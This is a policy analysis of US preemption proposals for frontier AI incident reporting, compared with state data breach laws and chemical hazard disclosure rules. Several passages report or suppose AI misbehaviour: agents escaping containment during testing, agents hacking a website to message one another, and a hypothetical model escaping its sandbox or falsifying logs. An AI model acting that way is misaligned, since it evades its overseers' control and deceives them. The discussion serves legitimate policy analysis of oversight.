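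What else the ban would cover depends on the meaning of "development". The draft defines this as a developer's acts on a model "prior to its deployment", including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, and it exempts laws about later activities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", but courts would probably consider what a state law does as well as how its drafters labeled it. Bullock cites the slaughterhouse case, in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling certain meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same logic, a chatbot law could be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial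 Intelligence Act* also raises the question of where development ends and deployment begins.

A state that required reports of accidents among a released model's customers could argue that its rule concerned deployment. A similar rule for a model still in testing would be much harder to defend against preemption, even though OpenAI's agents escaped during testing in July.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

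Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption clause, section 9 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the areas of risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

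The bill appears to cover state laws already in force. Section 9 forbids states to enforce the laws it covers as well as to adopt them, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. A state could still argue from the word "new" that existing duties are exempt, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which praised the bill, described it as taking precedence over "new state laws".

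The federal duty in this version was stronger than in the June draft. It still covered stolen model weights and loss of control without requiring an injury, and it added the deception category. Reports were due within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The table compares both House proposals with the state laws.

| Disclosure question | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
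| Who must report? | Weaker: exempts developers with $50 million or less in revenue | Equal |
| What triggers a report? | Mixed: needs no harm, but omits deception | Stronger: needs no harm for stolen weights or loss of control, and includes deception |
| How soon? | Equal to California, weaker than New York and Illinois | Stronger than California, equal to New York and Illinois |
| In what detail? | Similar, with federal power to write rules | The same basic facts, plus any the regulator adds |
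| Who may see it? | Stronger for state attorneys general, who can opt in; no public access | The same, plus an anonymized annual report to Congress |
| Who can enforce the duty? | Stronger: federal and state attorneys general | Stronger: federal and opted-in state attorneys general, with fines for smaller frontier developers too |

Some of these gains are conditional. In the July bill, a state attorney general who has opted in can sue, but the state's case pauses if the US attorney general sues over the same violations. A limited federal suit could therefore delay a more ambitious state one. Both proposals allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the June version may still be less strict than the state laws, which do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day.

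The July bill would also stop states from requiring some reports that no federal agency would collect. Section 9 bars states from requiring developers to report safety or security incidents involving "an AI model" of any size to any government body, including a "material failure of a safety mitigation". The federal duty covers only four kinds of incident at companies above the computing threshold. A state therefore could not require reports of safeguards that failed before anything got out of control, or reports from developers just under the threshold. The new under secretary for AI security could raise the threshold but not lower it, so expanding coverage would take an act of Congress, while reducing it would not. This is the problem Buzbee identified with ceilings. The June ban would have expired after three years, while section 9 has no end date.

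States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate companies that only deploy AI. For instance, a state could probably require reports about chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves, but it probably couldn't require developers to file the same reports about adults.

The bill would also affect what lawsuits and records requests could reveal. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors, who would be immune from suits over catastrophic harm except in cases of willful misconduct causing death or serious injury. Even then, a plaintiff could not demand an auditor's records until the court had resolved any early motion to dismiss. The auditors' assessments would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The incident reports have no such express exemption, but the act's general protection for confidential business information might cover much of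 their content, and the under secretary would have to restrict the reports to staff who need them.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill, which Gold (2026) reported on September 10 they might introduce within a week, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the negotiators were Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and their draft would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models. The senators had published no text, and the reported terms did not include a federal duty to report incidents. If the final bill had no such duty, it would have the same effect on incident reports as the moratorium, even though it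 regulated AI companies more heavily in other ways. By October the senators appeared far from a deal, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Hashim also warned that passing the bill could forestall stronger regulation later.

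### The December bills

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious frontier AI bills that do not preempt stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The original version, less than five months earlier, had proposed to displace SB 53. The others are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

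The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how they would control models. Hashim and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of an incident without waiting for a report.

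Under each of these bills, stronger state duties on the six disclosure questions would set a minimum, because a developer would still have to report to the state regardless of the federal rule. But a state law could be stronger on one question and weaker on another. For example, California's 15-day deadline is looser than the 72 hours in the July FRONTIER Act, but a future California law could require far more detail. If "stronger" applied to the statute as a whole, a court would have to decide whether the deadline or the detail mattered more. Comparing the laws one requirement at a time would be simpler and would let a state keep every provision that goes beyond the federal minimum.

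### A model escapes and nobody is hurt

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased model in an isolated environment. The model finds a software flaw, gets onto the company's wider network and runs there for six hours before an engineer shuts it down. It deceives nobody, copies no model weights and causes no injury or damage.

Under the three state laws, the developer probably would not have to report the escape to anyone, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the June draft, the escape would very likely be reportable, because the federal definition does not require harm. The developer would have to notify CAISI within 15 days, and state attorneys general who had opted in would also receive the report. Preemption therefore does not always reduce disclosure, since in this case more officials would be informed under the federal bill than under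 state law.

If the model instead stays inside its environment but falsifies its activity logs to hide what it is doing, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report this to the state agencies unless the test was designed to provoke deception. With that state duty suspended for three years, the developer would not have to report the episode to anyone unless it also amounted to a loss of control, because the June draft omits deception.

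A floor bill could cover both events. The table's last column is for a hypothetical bill with the July FRONTIER Act's reporting terms but without section 9.

| Event | State laws | June draft | Floor bill with July reporting terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless escape, no deception | Nobody | CAISI within 15 days; opted-in attorneys general | Commerce Department within 72 hours; opted-in attorneys general |
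| Dangerous deception, no escape | California within 15 days; New York and Illinois within 72 hours | Probably nobody | Commerce Department within 72 hours; opted-in attorneys general; state agencies as now |
| Could a state ask for more? | Yes | Not about models in development, for three years | Yes |

The public would have no right to read the developer's report in any of these cases. But under the July bill, if the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk and issued a final order restricting the model, the department would have to publish the order, with redactions. A harmless escape that engineers had already contained would probably not lead to such an order.

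Companies do stay quiet about such events. In September 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks before the story appeared and "kept it under wraps". A federal rule that required companies to report incidents even when no one was injured might have alerted the government sooner, but the public would still have depended on Reuters to learn of the hack.

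A broad trigger also has drawbacks. The July bill does not define "loss of control". If the term covered every lapse of the kind OpenAI admitted to California, and developers faced daily fines for missing the deadline, they might report every minor escape and leave the regulator to find the serious ones. A better definition could fix this without again requiring that someone be hurt.

### The case for one national rule

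Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a single standard would protect every American while giving developers "the clarity they need to invest and build responsibly". The practical complaint about incident reports is duplication. From January 2027, one event could require filings in three states, on two different deadlines, and more states may follow. This duplication is a good reason to create a federal report but a weaker reason to ban state reports, because all three states already provide for accepting a suitable federal report in place of their own.

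The cost to small firms is a stronger reason to override other disclosure laws. Trahan's office singled out California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size, including start-ups and open-source developers, to post summaries of their training data. Incident-reporting laws such as SB 53 apply only above a computing threshold that few companies reach, so relief for small firms is not a reason to override them.

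The most persuasive of these arguments is that the federal government has more expertise. Bullock argues that it will almost certainly be the one to seriously regulate advanced AI, because it has far more regulatory capacity than any state and only it can realistically do high-stakes national security work. Building that capacity takes years, so Bullock wants Congress to start now. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, and Trahan's office expected CAISI to work with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, those agencies would have classified information about the thief that California's emergency office would not. They would need a report of the theft to use that information, but California could receive the report too.

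Bullock concedes that the plan depends on the Commerce Department doing its job, and notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Trahan's office said the federal government would not be "a single point of failure" because state attorneys general could receive the reports and enforce the rules. State enforcement would protect against weak federal enforcement but not against a badly written rule, because the attorneys general could enforce only the duties Congress had written.

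### The case for a federal floor

Supporters of a floor worry most about laws that states have not written yet. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws "into a federal ceiling". He said state lawmakers had been a backstop for tech accountability during two decades in which Congress had stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

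Bullock reached a similar conclusion about the June draft despite calling it the best federal framework yet proposed. SB 53 and its counterparts were meant as a foundation, and Bullock expects states to pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. States have also found AI laws much easier to pass than Congress has. A three-year ban could therefore leave the country with 2026 rules while the models changed, so Bullock considered the draft "net-negative as written." A history of incident reporting under SB 53 gives this argument some support. The law's first year exposed a gap in its coverage of harmless loss of control, which a state legislature could close in one session.

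Bullock does not insist on a floor, however, and would call it "a very reasonable compromise" if Congress created robust federal rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting and overrode only the state laws on those subjects. The July FRONTIER Act came close to this, but its ban on state incident reporting was broader than the federal reporting duty. For an even exchange, Congress would have to limit the ban to the incidents and companies that the federal rule covers, leaving states free to require reporting on the rest.

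## Data breach notification: state laws without a general federal ceiling

States began requiring companies to disclose data breaches more than twenty years before they did the same for AI incidents. California passed the first such law in 2002, and other states copied and extended it. Members of Congress have tried since 2005 to replace the state laws with one national rule, but no general rule has passed. This history shows how disclosure develops when states can change their own requirements, and the failed bills show what a federal ceiling would have removed.

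### California's law and the ChoicePoint breach

The governor approved the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002) in September 2002, and it took effect on July 1, 2003. It covered state agencies and companies doing business in California that held a resident's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a financial account number and its access code. If an unauthorized person acquired that data unencrypted, the holder had to tell the resident "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay" (as reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework), though police could ask for a delay. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, opposed the bill in a letter, *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (2002), predicting that it would "neither reduce nor prevent identity theft".

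The law's first famous case involved ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal records for background checks. Criminals posing as small businesses had opened accounts with it. ChoicePoint detected possible fraud in October 2004 and told the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department first, according to Insurance Journal (2005). The company said the lead investigator asked it in November to wait until January before telling consumers, to avoid compromising the investigation. Once it had permission, it sent letters to about 35,000 Californians.

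News of the letters broke on February 14, 2005. Two days later ChoicePoint announced it would write to another 110,000 people outside California, bringing the total to 145,000 (Associated Press, *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring*, 2005). By the end of the year it had notified roughly 163,000. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, found that at least 800 people were victims of identity theft (InternetNews, *ChoicePoint Settles With 44 States in Data Losses*).

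ChoicePoint said it widened the notice because investigators had told it that the fraud ring was national. *ChoicePoint*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, says the company at first refused to notify anyone outside California because no law required it to. *Treating Personal Data Too Casually*, a Los Angeles Times column, attributes the change to a public outcry. The timing supports the critics, since the sheriff's investigation had been running for months when ChoicePoint widened the notice, while the news coverage had been running for two days. On either account, people across the country learned of the theft because California law required the company to notify Californians.

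California's law also affected how ChoicePoint counted the victims. According to the ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case*, the company admitted in a securities filing that its count of 145,000 covered only records accessed after July 1, 2003, the day the law took effect. Two fraudsters had accessed at least 7,000 ChoicePoint records in 2002, when no state required notice, yet the company's chief executive told reporters that the later incident was a first.

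### What determines how much a breach law discloses

All fifty states have had a breach notification law since 2018, when Alabama and South Dakota became the last two to pass one, but the laws differ in important ways.

The most disputed difference among state laws is what triggers notice. California requires notice once an unauthorized person has acquired the data, or the company reasonably believes so. Many other states add a harm threshold, which excuses a company from giving notice if it concludes the breach is unlikely to hurt anyone. Laura Moy of the Open Technology Institute, a policy group, told Congress in March 2015 that seven states and the District of Columbia had no such threshold, and that another 26 states had thresholds that were not specifically about financial harm (House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing record, *Discussion Draft of H.R. ___, the Data Security and Breach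 Notification Act*, 2016).

The argument for a threshold is that people who get a letter about every misdirected email may ignore the one that matters. Yael Weinman, who represented technology companies at the same hearing, warned that a broad trigger could lead to "over-notification". But a threshold leaves the breached company to judge the risk. Moy (2015), in *Laura Moy Testimony*, argued to another House committee that the company may lack both the information and the incentive to do this well, and that the analysis can delay notice. If a company wrongly decides there is no risk, the mistake is also hard to detect, because nobody outside hears of the breach. SB 53's deception category has the same weakness because it also relies on the developer's own judgment.

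States have also expanded the kinds of data their laws cover. California added medical and health insurance information a few years after its law took effect. In 2013 it added user names and email addresses in combination with a password (California Board of Psychology, *SB 46 (Corbett)*, 2013). By then an email password could open many other accounts, so it was much more useful to an identity thief than it had been in 2002.

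Deadlines came later than the requirement to notify "without unreasonable delay," which is open to wide interpretation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *AB 1035* (2019), gave the example of Google, which learned of a breach affecting half a million accounts in March 2018 and disclosed it in October. The bill proposed a limit of 45 days. In October 2025, California amended its law to require notice within 30 days of discovery, with exceptions for police needs and for work to establish the scope of the breach and restore the system (LegiScan, *CA SB446*, 2025).

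Some states require a company to report a breach to the government as well as to the people affected. By 2018, Massachusetts and 24 other states required notice to a state regulator such as the attorney general, according to *Prepared Statement of Sara Cable* (2018), testimony from a Massachusetts assistant attorney general. Some of those states publish what they receive. California's attorney general posts the letters for breaches affecting more than 500 residents. The Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation's *Data Breach Notification Report* names the organization however small the breach. Its entries for January 12, 2015 include American Express, with seven residents affected, and a credit union that had exposed one person's information on paper. The public learns far more from these disclosures than it will learn about AI incidents under SB 53, whose annual summary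 must be anonymized.

### A stolen file under H.R. 1770 and under California law

The Data Security and Breach Notification Act of 2015, H.R. 1770, came closer to replacing state breach notification laws than most such bills. Republicans Marsha Blackburn, Michael Burgess and Fred Upton and Democrat Peter Welch introduced it in April 2015, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it the next day, 29 to 20. The committee's report, *Data Security and Breach Notification Act of 2015* (2017), includes the bill's text and a dissent from two senior Democrats. The House never voted on the bill.

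Suppose a summer camp company discovers that a hacker has copied an unencrypted file with the names and medical histories of 6,000 California campers. Under California law as of 2015, the company must write to every family and send a sample of the letter to the attorney general, who posts it online.

H.R. 1770 would not have required a company running a summer camp to tell anyone about a breach of medical histories. The bill's list of personal information included Social Security numbers, account numbers and login details, but not medical histories. It exempted hospitals and insurers covered by federal health privacy law, which have their own breach rule, but that law does not normally cover a summer camp. California could not have required notice either, because the bill barred any state rule on breaches of "data in electronic form", which it defined as any data stored electronically. The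 ban on state law was therefore much wider than the federal duty. The July 2026 FRONTIER Act had the same mismatch between its ban on state AI incident reporting and its federal duty.

Now suppose the file also contains Social Security numbers. Both laws apply, and the table compares them.

| Disclosure question | California law in 2015 | H.R. 1770 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Businesses and state agencies | Most businesses and nonprofits, but not health-care bodies or many financial firms |
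| What triggers a report? | An unauthorized person acquires the data | The same, unless there is no reasonable risk of identity theft, fraud or economic harm |
| How soon? | Without unreasonable delay | Without unreasonable delay, and within 30 days of securing the system and identifying the breach's impact |
| In what detail? | The data taken, the dates and a general description of the incident | The data taken and the dates, but no description of the incident |
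| Who may see it? | The families; the attorney general and the public, if more than 500 residents are affected | The families; the FTC and the Secret Service or FBI, if more than 10,000 people are affected |
| Who can enforce the duty? | The attorney general and injured customers | The FTC, or state attorneys general if the FTC has not sued first |

The families would probably get a letter either way, since stolen Social Security numbers carry an obvious risk of fraud. H.R. 1770 rightly put the burden on the company, requiring notice unless it found no reasonable risk. The digital rights group CDT praised this feature in the 2015 draft but criticized the draft's preemption clause.

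The federal deadline could allow much more than 30 days after a theft was discovered, because the 30 days started only once the company had secured its system and worked out what the hacker had taken. If the company discovered the theft on March 1 and that work took 60 days, the 30 days would start on April 30 and end on May 30. The federal requirement to act without unreasonable delay might force the company to send the letter sooner, but California already had that requirement.

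Regulators would lose more information than the families would. A breach affecting 6,000 people would fall below the threshold for notifying the FTC, and the company would not have to notify California's attorney general of a breach of any size. The state could still sue if it found out some other way. At up to $1,000 for each letter not sent, the penalty could in theory reach $6 million, but the bill capped the total that all state attorneys general could collect at $2.5 million. The FTC's cap for a first violation was $17.52 million.

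### The dispute over one national rule

The committee's majority argued that 47 different state laws confused consumers and complicated compliance for companies trying to secure their systems after a breach. The dissenters answered that consumers had not reported any confusion. The burden on companies is easier to believe, because a company with customers in every state has to work out which residents are entitled to a letter and what each letter must contain, while its staff have more urgent work to do. Mallory Duncan of the National Retail Federation called the state laws "traps for the unwary" for a mid-sized company or a start-up dealing with a breach. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, later argued both that the state laws confused consumers and that they made compliance complicated for companies.

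Supporters also pointed out that the bill would have required reasonable data security nationwide, when only 12 states had laws on the subject. It would also have let the FTC fine companies that failed to give notice of breaches. Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chairman who then co-chaired a coalition of communications companies, told the committee that consumers would be better off under the bill. That may well have been true for people in states with weak laws.

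In July 2015, 47 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose preemption. They argued that states had adapted their laws to new threats faster than Congress could, and that a federal agency could not pursue every breach that mattered locally. The second argument has some weight, because the Congressional Budget Office expected the FTC to hire two additional staff to carry out H.R. 1770, and Massachusetts alone had received notice of 2,314 breaches in 2013.

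The attorneys general were particularly worried about losing those notices. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office wrote in a letter to the committee, *The Data Security and Breach Notification Act of 2015* (2015), that about 97 percent of the breaches reported in 2013 had involved fewer than 10,000 people, and that these had affected 74 people on average. If other states were similar, it warned, neither state nor federal regulators would hear of most breaches. Cable made the same argument in 2018 against another draft bill, which set the federal threshold at 5,000 people. Of more than 3,800 breaches reported to Massachusetts in 2017, fewer than 1 percent had affected 5,000 or more residents, and over 93 percent had affected fewer than 100.

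These figures understate the size of some breaches, because Massachusetts counts only its own residents. The state has about 2 percent of the US population, so a breach spread evenly across the country that reached 100 Massachusetts residents would involve roughly 5,000 people nationwide. Most of the 93 percent would therefore probably still have fallen below the 2018 threshold, but a minority of the breaches that looked small would have been large national ones.

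The 2018 draft also set a higher threshold for notifying customers. A company would have had to notify them only if its investigation found a reasonable chance that they had already lost money or had their identities stolen, so it could wait until the harm had happened. Cable pointed out that it may be impossible to trace a case of identity theft to a particular breach.

The dispute was also about how strong the federal standard should be. One Democratic alternative to H.R. 1770 would also have preempted state laws, but with a broader definition of personal information, no financial-harm trigger and a requirement to notify state attorneys general. Another, from Anna Eshoo of California, would have made California's standards a national floor. The committee rejected both. Moy preferred a floor but was willing to discuss a ceiling if it preserved the protections consumers already had. The retailers'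 representative agreed that Congress owed it to the states "not to adopt a weak law".

Even a strong ceiling would have had trouble with new kinds of data. At the March 2015 hearing, Representative Adam Kinzinger asked about a Florida law that covered email addresses and passwords. In April, the committee adopted his amendment adding them to the bill, H.R. 1770. Members had noticed the omission because a state had already acted on it. If the bill had passed, no state could have made the next such addition, and a subcommittee had already rejected a proposal to let the FTC update the bill's definition of personal information. Jessica Rich, who ran consumer protection at the FTC, told the hearing that facial recognition and location data were both sensitive, and that her agency would not have thought to protect them a few years before.

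The argument has since moved to broader privacy bills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (2026) supported H.R. 8413, which would set one national privacy standard, because it would end a "growing patchwork" of state laws. The Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *SECURE Data Act Letter* (2026) opposed the bill and listed breach notification laws among the state protections at risk.

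### What researchers have found

In 2002, the fund industry predicted that notice would not reduce identity theft. This prediction could be tested because states adopted their laws in different years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not. It estimated that adoption reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

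That effect is modest, and the estimate is uncertain. Many victims never complain to the FTC, and notification letters may prompt people to check their accounts and report fraud they would otherwise have missed. ChoicePoint also sent letters to people in states without a breach law, as did any company that chose to notify everyone at once. These letters narrow the measured difference between states with and without a law, so the true effect could be larger than the estimate.

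*Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* (Bisogni, 2016) examined 445 notifications that organizations issued in 2014. The paper raised underreporting as a problem and considered how a federal law might address it. The notification letters are good evidence of what companies disclose when they decide to notify, but poor evidence on harm thresholds, because a company that relies on a threshold sends no letter.

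For that reason, the clearest evidence on thresholds comes from comparing legal texts. The dissenters on H.R. 1770 counted 38 state laws that required notice in more circumstances than the bill did. By that count, the bill would have narrowed the legal duty to notify in most of the country, but the count doesn't measure how many fewer notices companies would have sent. Some companies would have kept notifying customers voluntarily, and others would have judged the risk in their own favor.

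None of this research can show how a federal ceiling would have affected disclosure, because Congress never enacted one. The 6.1 percent estimate compares having a state law with having none, whereas H.R. 1770 would have replaced state laws of varying strength with a federal one. That might have increased notice in the three states that still had no law in 2015 and reduced it in California.

### The health-data rule as a federal floor

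In 2009 Congress did create a breach rule for health data, which requires hospitals, insurers and others covered by the federal health privacy law to tell patients about a breach within 60 days of discovering it. These organizations must notify patients unless they can demonstrate a low probability that someone compromised the data. They must also keep the evidence, which makes a decision not to notify easier to check than it would have been under H.R. 1770.

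The federal rule preempts a state provision only if the two conflict, so stricter state laws can remain in force. A shorter state deadline does not conflict, because a hospital in a state with a 30-day limit can satisfy both laws by writing to its patients within 30 days. State attorneys general can also enforce the federal rule, and Cable cited this arrangement as proof that federal and state enforcement can work side by side.

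The rule also requires organizations to report every breach to the Department of Health and Human Services. They must report breaches affecting 500 or more people within the same 60 days, and the department lists these on a public website with the organization's name, the number of people affected and the type of breach. They report smaller breaches once a year. If a hospital had lost the 6,000 medical histories in the summer camp example, the department would have published the breach. H.R. 1770 would not have required the camp company to notify anyone about losing the same file.

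The health rule shows that the federal government can set a national definition and keep a single public list without a ceiling on state laws. However, a hospital chain still has to track the requirements of each state where its patients live. Fifty separate deadlines are a burden, although a company can reduce it by meeting the shortest one everywhere.

### Federal cyber incident reporting

The newest federal duty is to report to the government rather than the public. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in 16 sectors, such as energy and health care, to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The act exempts these reports from federal and state public records laws. It leaves state breach laws in place, so a power company that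 loses its customers' data will have to file a confidential report with CISA and notify the customers.

These duties take effect only through a detailed rule that CISA has been slow to finish. The act's deadline for the rule passed in fall 2025, according to a law firm's alert, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). In July 2026, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target date, after a lapse in the department's funding had delayed meetings with industry. The final rule had still not appeared that September, when the law firm Covington published *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). By then the act had been law for four and a half years, whereas California's breach law took effect nine months after it was signed.

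The delay has done less harm than it might have because companies have still had to obey the state laws. If an AI statute ended state reporting duties on the day it passed and left the federal duty to a later rule, neither duty would apply until that rule took effect. It would be safer to keep each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it has taken effect.

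## Chemical hazards: a federal ceiling at work and a federal floor in the community

In the 1980s the federal government set two kinds of disclosure rule for hazardous chemicals. A workplace standard requires employers to tell workers what chemicals they are handling, and it overrides state laws on the subject. A community right-to-know act requires plants to tell neighbors and fire departments what they store and release, but it leaves state laws in force. Unlike the general breach-notification bills, both rules took effect, so their records show how a federal ceiling and a federal floor worked in practice.

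### The workplace standard and the state laws it displaced

In 1975, an advisory committee recommended labels, data sheets and training for workers. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a narrower rule in January 1981, withdrew it a month later and issued a final standard in November 1983. By then about twelve states and six local governments had their own rules, according to OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1983), and about thirteen other states had considered bills.

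Under the standard, chemical manufacturers and importers decided which of their products were hazardous, labeled the containers and wrote a safety data sheet on each product's ingredients, dangers and safe handling. Factory employers had to show workers the sheets and train them. This gave factory workers in most states rights that state law had not. Workers in states with their own laws could gain too. Joan Parker of the New York State Council on Occupational Safety and Health told OSHA that New York's law had admirable aims but "there is no enforcement".

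State laws also helped OSHA win industry support. The National Paint and Coatings Association complained of "the threat of 50 different chemical hazard warning systems" and asked OSHA to override state rules, much as food makers later asked Congress for a single nutrition label.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave OSHA this power. Once OSHA sets a safety standard on an issue, a state can regulate that issue only under a plan that OSHA has approved. The state's rule must be at least as effective as the federal one, and OSHA wanted any state with a different chemical rule to show a compelling need for it. Two dozen states and territories had approved plans, but New Jersey, New York, Massachusetts and Illinois did not. A state that adopts a plan also takes on enforcement costs that the federal government would otherwise pay.

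### *Auchter* and the limits of the first standard

The 1983 standard covered only manufacturing, which had about a third of the workforce and more than half of reported chemical illnesses. It also let a manufacturer keep a chemical's identity secret even if a competitor could discover it by analyzing the product. A treating doctor or nurse could get the name in an emergency. Otherwise, health professionals had to ask in writing, explain why they needed it and sign a confidentiality agreement. Workers had no right to the name. Robert Hughey, New Jersey's environmental commissioner, called the federal rules "a disservice to states which would adopt stronger methods" in The Christian Science Monitor's *States dispute federal plan to protect workers from chemicals*.

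Unions, the consumer group Public Citizen and several states challenged the standard in the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *United Steelworkers of America v. Thorne G. Auchter* (1985), the court upheld the preemption of state disclosure laws for factory workers. The states had argued that the rule was a record-keeping regulation, which would not automatically displace their laws. The court answered that poor communication about chemicals was itself a workplace hazard, so a rule to correct it was a safety standard. But the judges seemed uneasy that OSHA was partly motivated by a wish to spare companies from multiple state laws, which they called "arguably at odds" with Congress's intention to create a federal floor.

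The court also made OSHA strengthen the standard, which gave spray painters in a factory a right to data sheets and training but did not cover spray painters who used the same product on a building site. The court told OSHA to extend the standard to other industries unless it could explain why that was not feasible. It also held that a chemical's identity is not a trade secret if competitors can readily discover it, and that workers and their union representatives must have access to genuine trade secrets. Workers and representatives would still have to ask in writing and, if the manufacturer insisted, sign a confidentiality agreement. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1986) made both changes to the trade secret rules.

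Public Citizen lost on another point, its request that OSHA treat every chemical on a federal registry of toxic substances as hazardous. The court accepted OSHA's objection that the registry was too broad, since it included substances found in nearly every household. Except for chemicals on a few mandatory lists, manufacturers continued to decide for themselves whether their products were hazardous. According to *Hazardous Mix* (1988), a critique of the standard, a manufacturer that found a product hazardous took on extensive labeling and reporting duties, while one that found it harmless could label it with only a trade name or code name.

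### What *Hughey* left of New Jersey's law

New Jersey's 1983 law was meant for the public as well as workers. State agencies drew up one list of workplace hazards and another of environmental hazards. Employers completed a survey for each list and sent copies to the state, the county health department, and the local fire and police departments. Anyone could write to the state to see the surveys.

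Business groups argued that federal law preempted the entire state law. In *New Jersey State Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey*, the Third Circuit (1985) rejected that argument and reviewed the law section by section. It held that the federal standard displaced sections that mainly protected factory workers but generally not those that protected the public, because OSHA has authority only over workplace safety.

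| Part of New Jersey's law | In factories | In other workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| State lists of hazardous substances | Survived | Survived |
| Environmental surveys | Survived | Survived |
| Workplace surveys | Preempted | Survived until a federal standard took effect |
| Labels to warn workers | Preempted | Survived until a federal standard took effect |
| Labels for firefighters and the public | Left open in 1985, mostly survived in 1989 | Survived |

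The later decision on labels appears in the Environmental Law Reporter's *New Jersey Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey* (1989).

The ruling left most of the law in place, but people outside the factory still lost information. New Jersey could no longer make a factory report a chemical to the fire department, or to anyone else, if the chemical was on the workplace list but not on the environmental list. OSHA's standard for warning workers had displaced that requirement but did not make up for the loss, because its data sheets went to employers and workers.

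New Jersey could keep its environmental surveys only because OSHA's authority was narrow. Congress can write a broader preemption clause. The ban in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act, for example, covered reports to any government body, so a state probably could not have kept requiring AI incident reports by arguing that they served emergency planning.

### Which workers gained from the wider standard

After *Auchter*, OSHA began collecting more evidence on whether other industries could comply. The steelworkers' union asked the court to hold the agency in contempt, and in May 1987 the court gave OSHA 60 days to act. That August, OSHA extended the standard to every industry under its authority. It estimated in the Federal Register (1987) that 18.4 million workers in the newly covered industries were exposed to hazardous chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also receives pesticide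 incident reports, continued to regulate farmworkers' exposure to pesticides in the field.

Many of those workers already had rights under state law. By 1987 about 32 states had laws covering workplaces outside manufacturing. OSHA had counted twelve states in 1983, but it used a looser category of law, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, states had evidently kept legislating where the first standard left them room. The 1987 extension displaced those laws except in states with approved plans. OSHA wrote that the extension would displace state laws that merely supplemented the federal standard as well as those that conflicted with it.

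The effect on workers depended on where they lived. A hospital cleaner in a state with no law gained labels, data sheets and training. Some workers in Wisconsin and Illinois probably gained as well, because those states exempted consumer products such as oven cleaner unless workers' exposure was "significantly greater" than a consumer's, and OSHA's exemption was narrower. A private-sector worker in New Jersey lost the right to see the employer's workplace survey and the state's fact sheets on the chemicals in it, and had to rely on data sheets written by manufacturers.

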